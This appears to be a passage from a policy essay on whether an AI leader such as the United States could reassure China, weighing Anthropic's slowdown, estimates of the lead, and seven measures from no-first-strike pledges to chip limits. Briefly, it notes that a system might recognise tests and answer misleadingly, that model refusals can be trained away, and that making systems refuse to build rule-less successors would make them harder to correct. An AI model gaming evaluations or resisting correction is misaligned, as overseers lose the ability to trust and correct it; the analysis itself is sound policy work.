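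It is harder to say whether a rival should treat the company and the state as one. Chinese military researchers had done so with AlphaGo, and some events of 2026 supported that view. In June the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cited reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, to conduct offensive cyber operations with AI. The Commerce Department had also just ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models.

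However, TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This refusal shows that Anthropic is not just an arm of the US government.

Whether Anthropic acts for the American state or independently, its position does not help the slowdown reassure China. If it acts for the state, its work for the National Security Agency undercuts its statements about safety. If it is independent, its restraint does not bind the state, which can turn to a competitor. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the military arrangement that Anthropic had refused.

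Competition also limits how much one company's pause can reduce the country's lead, which can shrink by no more than that company's lead over its closest American competitor. Suppose the best American company is three months ahead of the best Chinese one and one month ahead of the second-best American one. If it stops for six weeks, the second American company overtakes it, and the American lead falls from three months to two. If it stops for a year, the lead is still two months.

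Anthropic had made a similar argument itself before Amodei's September essay, saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing (Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). A Chinese planner could therefore accept that Anthropic was sincere and still see no reason to relax.

The American government's own signals pointed towards competition. Trump, Bessent and Johnson had all said that the country must stay ahead. On 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's second essay, a rule took effect requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A government judging another's intentions will give more weight to such a rule than to an executive's essay.

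Washington's position could change. The Democrats won the House in November, and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had promised to make AI regulation a top priority. Unlike a pause by one company, a law that slowed every American company would be an act of the state and would reduce the national lead, but a later Congress could repeal it.

### The fear of handing China the lead

The main American objection to slowing down is that China would not. Amodei told CBS that this was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. How strong this objection is depends on how far behind China is, and estimates of that gap vary depending on what they measure.

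| Estimate | What it compares | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's AI Index, 2026 | Performance of the best American and Chinese models | 2.7 percent |
| Sebastian Raschka, 3 December 2026 | The best Chinese model that anyone can download and the best public closed models | About three months |
| Epoch AI, 16 October 2026 | Freely downloadable models and the best closed ones, in cybersecurity | Six to seven months |

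The Stanford figure comes from Qi's article. Raschka's comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and Epoch AI's comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The Asia Society's estimate is close to Raschka's.

All of these estimates compare publicly available models. In his second essay, Amodei mentions a frontier model that Anthropic was restricting even among its own staff, so the true lead may be longer. If American companies stop releasing their best models but keep working on them, the visible gap closes even though the real one may grow. A Chinese analyst who saw fewer American releases could not tell whether the Americans had slowed down or only become more secretive.

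A waiting period of 60 to 90 days could use up two thirds or all of a three-month lead if only American companies waited and they gained nothing from the time. The loss would be smaller in practice, because the rule would restrict one use of a new model while other work continued. But a company that waited after every major model would lose time again with each one.

In defense of slowing down, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to draw on. If that is right, the American lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay, and Chinese companies would be slowed by an American restraint they had no say in.

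Another reply is that safety measures would reduce America's lead very little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the safety rules under discussion would reduce it by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, to about 9.8 or 9.9 times China's. The estimate covers rules such as testing, but not waiting periods of several months. According to the post, most people who want a full pause want one that includes China.

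Amodei replied that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei backed three bills on chips for this purpose.

These replies may persuade Johnson, but they make the slowdown less reassuring to China. If slower development loses the United States almost no ground to China, an aggressive American government could accept it as easily as a restrained one. If chip controls make up for whatever ground is lost, the burden of the American pause falls on China. Amodei had to convince Americans that they would stay ahead, and he made that argument in public, where the Chinese could read it.

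Kennedy's assurances to his generals about underground testing created a milder form of this problem in 1963. In 2026, the assurances to the American audience appeared in the same essays as the proposal to coordinate with China.

Some American proposals relied less on China's trust. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid progress and to prepare verification methods. Both governments had said publicly that AI needs guardrails or human control, so work on verification could begin while each still suspected the other of wanting to dominate.

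## Measures an AI leader could take, tested one by one

The American companies that slowed down in 2026 could not make promises for the American government, which can offer stronger measures. How much a measure reassures a rival depends on whether an aggressive leader would also take it, whether the rival can see it, whether it still binds the leader after its lead has grown, and how fast the leader could undo it. In 2022 the United States made one promise about satellites and another about nuclear weapons, with very different results.

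### Two American pledges

On 18 April 2022 the Biden administration promised not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from the Earth's surface straight into a satellite. Russia had used such a missile the previous November to destroy one of its own ageing satellites (Kimball 2022, *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban*). The United States asked for nothing in return but said it wanted to establish a new international norm.

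Canada joined the pledge in May, and New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea followed by October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). All 27 members of the European Union later made the same commitment, which is not legally binding, according to European Spaceflight's *EU Member States Commit to Not Test Direct-Ascent ASAT Systems*. Of the countries that made the pledge, only the United States had ever carried out such a test. Russia and China had also carried out tests but had not joined by that October, according to Data Center Dynamics' *UK and South Korea pledge not to conduct anti-satellite weapons tests*. In Bidgood and Revill's 2026 study, Sarah Erickson found that the major space powers had still not reciprocated, although 54 companies in 17 countries had endorsed the pledge.

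Even an aggressive American government could easily have made this promise. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out that the United States depends heavily on satellites and has not announced a plan to field a dedicated anti-satellite weapon since the Cold War. The promise also allows tests that destroy nothing. Because the United States shot down a satellite in 2008 with a modified missile-defence interceptor, it could probably do so again without a new test.

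If the United States broke its promise not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, the debris would make the breach obvious. China's 2007 test created more than 3,500 trackable pieces of debris, and over 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. Debris endangers American satellites too, so a later American government would have its own reason to keep the promise. But a ban that most helps the country with the most to lose in orbit gives its rivals a reason not to join. Russia has instead promoted a pledge not to be the first to place weapons in space.

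In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department's public statement of nuclear policy, the United States pledged to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima in November 2024.

No foreign government can check a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control, because the software that supports nuclear command is among a state's most closely guarded secrets. An aggressive government would make the promise as readily as a restrained one, since neither wants a faulty program to start a nuclear war. China affirmed this promise but has not joined the satellite pledge, which it could verify much more easily. This is probably because human control protects both countries from the same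 accident and requires neither to give up anything it wants. China's agreement is therefore evidence of a shared interest, but little evidence that the two countries trust each other.

### Seven measures for AI

The table applies the same tests to seven measures an AI leader could take, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. The stronger measures are further from being ready to use.

| Measure | Would an aggressive leader copy it? | What can the rival see? | Does it bind after the lead grows? | How fast could the leader undo it? |
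|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge of no first strike | Yes | The words | No | In a day |
| Delaying a training run or holding back a model | Yes, if the delay is short | A missing product | Only if the lead really shrinks | As soon as training resumes |
| Disclosing computing capacity and admitting observers | Yes, if it has hidden sites | The declared sites | Only while access continues | In a day, but openly |
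| Domestic law with outside evaluators | Yes, unless the law covers the state's own weapons | The text and any published findings | Partly | In months, openly |
| Sovereignty rules for AI models | Yes, if it keeps an unrestricted copy | How public models behave | Only if every model has them | In days, secretly |
| Limits built into chips | Unlikely, if they cover all large collections of chips | The chips it can inspect | Yes, until unrestricted chips replace them | Probably in years |
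| Weapons that can only defend | Unlikely, if they replace other weapons | The weapons it can inspect | Yes, if few other weapons remain | As long as it takes to build others |

### A pledge of no first strike

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could promise never to strike first with weapons derived from AI. They define a first strike as an attack, nuclear or not, designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. A president could issue the policy as a national security memorandum, or the Pentagon could write it into its standing rules on when commanders may use force.

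A leader gives up almost nothing by promising not to use AI for a first strike, so the promise alone gives a rival little reason to believe it. It also leaves out much of what a rival would fear. A leader could use AI to manipulate another country's politics or ruin its economy without breaking the promise. American governments have tended to dismiss China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, so they should not be surprised if Beijing dismissed theirs.

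The Pentagon could make the promise slightly more credible by changing the rules for Special Access Programs, the security category that would probably cover new AI weapons. The defence secretary can currently waive normal reporting on such a program and inform only the leaders and a few staff of the relevant congressional committees. If the Pentagon ended that option for AI weapons, more people would know enough to object if a president decided to break the promise, though a rival would still have to trust that they would object.

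### Delaying a training run

A leader can refuse to start training a new model, or train it and not release it. Only refusing to train keeps the new capability from existing. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips to train but only a few to run.

Deleting the finished model would not reassure a rival either. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that it may be impossible to prove to another state that no copy survives. The best freely downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone.

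Testing the leader's public products would not be enough to reassure a rival. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that such tests miss models a state uses privately, for instance for cyberattacks or research. A dishonest developer might also recognize the tests and have its system give misleading answers.

Suppose a leader is six months ahead and its government bars all its companies from starting new training runs for three months. Both countries have been improving at the same steady pace, the rival carries on as before, and the leader's next model would take four months to train. When the halt ends, the rival's best model is only three months behind the best one the leader has released. The leader's actual loss depends on what it did during the halt.

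| What the leader did during the halt | Lead the rival sees when the halt ends | Real lead once the next model is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped both training and research | 3 months | 3 months |
| Stopped training but continued research | 3 months | About 4 to 5.5 months |
| Trained the next model in secret | 3 months | 6 months |

The middle row is based on estimates, cited by Barnett, that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow end, three months of research would cut the computing for the next model by about 24 percent. Training would then take three months instead of four, and the model would arrive two months late instead of three. At the fast end, training would take less than a month and a half, and the model would arrive about two weeks late.

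A sceptical analyst in the rival's government can't tell the three cases apart by watching for new products. An analyst who put the chance that the leader was restrained at 25 percent before the halt should keep it near 25 percent, since an aggressive leader would gladly stop releasing models while it trained the next one. Learning that the large training centres had also stopped work would be stronger evidence. If a restrained leader had a 70 percent chance of stopping them and an aggressive one a 20 percent chance, the analyst's estimate should rise to about 54 percent.

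The analyst would still not know how much the lost months mattered. If the leader needed a five-month lead to become dominant, a real cut to three months would prevent dominance for the time being. If it needed only two months, an aggressive leader could accept the halt and still pursue dominance. Nobody knows the true figure, perhaps not even the leader's own officials.

If the leader's first model after the halt were much better than expected given three months of lost work, the analyst would have good reason to think that training had continued. An ordinary model would be much weaker evidence that training had stopped, because the leader could be keeping a better one to itself.

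A real halt would help the rival catch up even if the rival's analysts never believed in it. But if the rival's leaders mistook the halt for a trick, they might take some dangerous step before they noticed they were catching up.

### Opening the data centres

Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, describe how a state could prove its restraint without an agreement or foreign inspectors. In this approach, which they call demonstrative verification, the state makes a precise public commitment, publishes the procedure it will use to prove compliance, and relies on tools anyone can use, such as commercial satellites. Their example is a country with 300 missile silos that promises to keep missiles in no more than 100.

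1. The country publishes the locations of all 300 silos.
2. It makes a secret list of 200 empty silos and publishes a coded fingerprint of each entry. The fingerprints do not reveal which silos are empty, but they prevent the country from changing the list unnoticed.
3. Every six months, a public source of random numbers, such as a lottery, selects an entry. This happens only a day before the demonstration, too late for the country to take out a missile.
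4. The country reveals which silo the entry refers to, opens it, and lets satellites photograph it or broadcasts the opening live.

A country that secretly kept 150 missiles in place would have missiles in 50 of the 200 silos it had listed as empty. Each draw would have a one-in-four chance of finding one, and four draws over two years would have a 68 percent chance. Over a decade, the country would reveal the locations of at most 20 empty silos.

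A leader in AI could borrow parts of this procedure by publishing a list of its large data centres, promising that some of them would do no training during a halt, and choosing by lottery which one to open. But this promise would be harder to check than whether a missile silo is empty. Loading a missile takes hours of heavy work that satellites may notice, while a data centre can switch from serving customers to training a model with little outward sign, and photographs can't show what its chips are calculating.

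Baker and colleagues therefore look at ways to check the computing itself. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared chips were doing what their owner said, and also that the owner had no large undeclared collection of chips. The report describes six largely independent ways of doing this:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
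- sensors that measure things such as electricity use;
- programs for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary spying.

The electricity sensors would help check a company's account of how it uses its data centre. If the company says it uses 60 percent of capacity to answer customers' questions and leaves the rest idle, but the power readings match 95 percent use, it would need to explain the difference. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the same results.

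Most of this equipment does not yet exist in a form that could withstand a determined state. Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Barnett adds that few researchers can advance the most powerful AI, so a government would struggle to recruit them into a secret project without anyone noticing.

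Openness also carries risks for the leader. A rival considering sabotage could use a published list of data centres to choose targets, and foreign observers might steal the methods they came to monitor. Military data centres are the hardest case, because they would worry a rival most and a government would be least willing to open them. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would then lose all the income and other benefits of running AI on those chips.

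The rival may also refuse to look at what it is shown. In January 2019 Russia displayed a missile that the United States said violated their treaty on intermediate-range weapons. In Bidgood and Revill's study, Dmitry Stefanovich writes that Washington and most NATO capitals seemingly ignored the event. Patton and Podvig's procedure makes refusal matter less because anyone can see the satellite images and lottery results, including allies and journalists whom a government may find harder to dismiss.

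### Laws at home

A law is harder to undo than an executive order because Congress has to repeal it in public, which usually takes months. But if the evaluators in the law Amodei outlined reported only to Washington, a Chinese official would have little information beyond its text. If the findings were published, both governments could learn from them.

Openness at home makes a country's other promises easier to check. Patton and Podvig point out that any independent observer can work out that American surface ships no longer carry nuclear weapons, because the United States reveals so much about its military plans and purchases. They think Russia has probably removed such weapons from its ships too, but are much less confident because Russian decisions are harder to follow.

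Domestic choices can also build trust between rivals who are too suspicious to risk an arms cut. A state that cuts its arms does badly if its rival does not, but a domestic reform has mostly the same benefits and drawbacks whatever the rival does. In 1986 Gorbachev released the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, later wrote that this impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest sceptics. The release gave the United States no military advantage, so Gorbachev did not have to trust Reagan first.

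The two-round example from the discussion of Kydd's game shows how this works. A restrained state there loses 1 if it cooperates and its rival cheats. Now let the first step be a domestic reform, and let b be the share of its payoff that the rival cannot affect. A restrained state gets 1 from the reform at home and 0.5 from the opposite policy. If it expects the rival to cheat, reform brings it b − (1 − b), and the opposite policy brings it 0.5b. It will choose reform when

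2b − 1 > 0.5b,

that is, when b is more than two thirds. Above that level, it will make the reform even if it is certain that its rival is aggressive.

An aggressive state gets a payoff of 1.5 from the opposite policy at home, so reform is a sacrifice for it. Suppose trust is only 0.2, which was too low for any arms cut to work in the original example, and each side can make reforms whose payoff does not depend on the other side. An aggressive state will then refuse any reform worth more than three eighths of the total stakes, while a restrained state will accept a reform of any size. Large reforms can therefore work, whereas an arms cut had to be carefully sized.

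The calculation assumes that a government's policy at home matches its aims abroad, which is often only partly true. Some American allies restrict free speech, for example. Liberal reforms are also not always the most reassuring acts. When Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, cracked down on Egyptian communists in 1958, American officials saw this as a reason to improve relations with him. Beijing would similarly look for signs that American policy at home was compatible with Chinese interests, and might care little how liberal it was.

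Laws that require AI companies to test their models would prevent some accidents in the United States whatever China did, so Congress could pass them without first trusting Beijing. But like OpenAI's pause, they would reveal little about American intentions towards China. A compulsory waiting period between models is riskier, because how much the United States would lose depends largely on whether Chinese companies wait too.

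A law that restricted the government's own use of AI weapons would address China's fear more directly. Patell and Guest propose giving Congress more control over the decision to attack. Presidents have often ordered limited strikes without asking Congress first, and the Obama and Trump administrations argued that air strikes on Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018 fell outside the usual limits. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", which it defined as combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack by AI weapons, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

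Covert operations are another gap. The president must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees about them in advance, but in "extraordinary circumstances" can tell only eight senior members, and can keep the full committees uninformed by renewing that claim after 180 days. Congress could set firm deadlines or require the president to inform more committees. Presidents tend to resist such limits, and Congress has not passed the recent war powers bills that Patell and Guest examined. But that resistance would make such a law informative to a rival, because a president who planned to use AI for conquest would have a strong reason to veto it.

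### Sovereignty rules for AI models

AI companies write documents, often called model specifications or constitutions, that set out how their systems should behave. They train the systems to follow these rules, for instance by rewarding answers that people judge to comply. Patell and Guest suggest adding a rule that American systems must respect other countries' sovereignty, as the United States has already promised to do in the United Nations Charter. A system with such a rule would refuse to help plan the conquest of another state.

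A modest version would be a public promise with procedures that make it somewhat harder to break. The government could require an audit whenever anyone removed the rule from a system, limit who could use the altered version, and change the document only through a public process. These steps would be a small burden, and officials who wanted to break the promise would need more people to cooperate.

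The ambitious version would make it impossible to use American AI for conquest, because every system would refuse to help. Patell and Guest call this kind of step a foreclosure guarantee, an act that makes later aggression very hard or impossible rather than just less worthwhile. No one can reliably build such systems today. Users regularly find ways to make systems break their rules, and anyone with a copy of a model can easily train it to stop refusing. A rival could also put thousands of questions to the public version and learn nothing about a military copy.

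Even a system that kept its rule might help with aggression in ways that nobody recognized. It could design a better battery or a new material that later went into a weapon. It could also help build a successor that lacked the rule. Developers could try to make each system refuse to build any successor without the rule, but this would deliberately make AI harder to correct, and they might be unable to fix a badly written rule.

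The two governments would also have to agree on what sovereignty means. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory, and the United States sells Taiwan weapons. A rule that let American AI help defend Taiwan would look to Beijing like permission to violate Chinese sovereignty, and a rule that forbade it would be very hard to pass in Washington.

### Limits built into chips

A rule enforced by hardware would be harder to remove than one built into a model. Engineers have proposed putting a secure device beside each AI chip to check work before the chip runs it. The device could refuse training jobs above a certain size, or any job that lacked approval. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology may take "several years" to develop.

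Both governments would have reason to distrust the device. The rival would worry that the leader, whose companies design the chips, had left a secret way around the limit. The leader would worry that the rival had found a way to shut down the leader's chips. Baker and colleagues propose open designs that both sides could examine, but they list checking finished chips against those designs as an unsolved problem.

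Existing chips are another obstacle. A leader that fitted the device only to new chips could keep training on its old ones, and replacing all the old ones would be very expensive. Some external devices might work with existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware.

The limit would be slow to undo once it covered nearly all chips, because a few factories make almost all the advanced ones. A leader that wanted unrestricted chips would have to order a new generation, and a rival tracking production might notice. Better training methods would weaken the limit in the meantime. If the computing needed to train a dangerous model fell by even a factor of three each year, a limit set at one-ninth of today's requirement would no longer prevent one after two years.

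Deciding which abilities to block is also hard. A rival would most want to stop the leader's AI from designing weapons, but medicine and engineering use many of the same abilities. A narrow limit might still let the AI design weapons, and a broad one might take away many of the benefits that made the leader want advanced AI.

### Weapons that can only defend

Patell and Guest's most ambitious proposal involves "active shields", an idea that the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1987. These are weapons with a built-in device that lets them fire only after the other side has attacked. A leader armed mainly with such weapons could protect itself but could not easily strike first, even if a later government wanted to.

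Governments already put locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorized use. Those locks restrain individual soldiers but not the state, which holds the codes. An active shield would need a lock that restrains its owner, and the rival would need to be sure that the owner could not remove the lock or build other weapons without one.

The weapon would also have to detect an attack. A leader planning aggression might feed it false signs of one to make it fire first. The rival might hide a real attack to keep the shield locked. Each side would therefore have an incentive to argue for a test it secretly knew how to fool, which would make it hard to agree on one. A simpler limit, such as making a missile disable itself on entering a particular country's airspace, would be easier to check because the weapon would only need to detect its own location.

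The Soviet Union feared that the United States might strike first from behind SDI. An AI leader that kept large offensive forces would likewise make its rival more anxious by adding a perfect shield, so the leader would have to give up many of its offensive weapons before building one.

Apart from these seven measures, a leader could keep some of its AI chips in a third country that could seize them if the leader broke its promise, or give its rival access to its best models.
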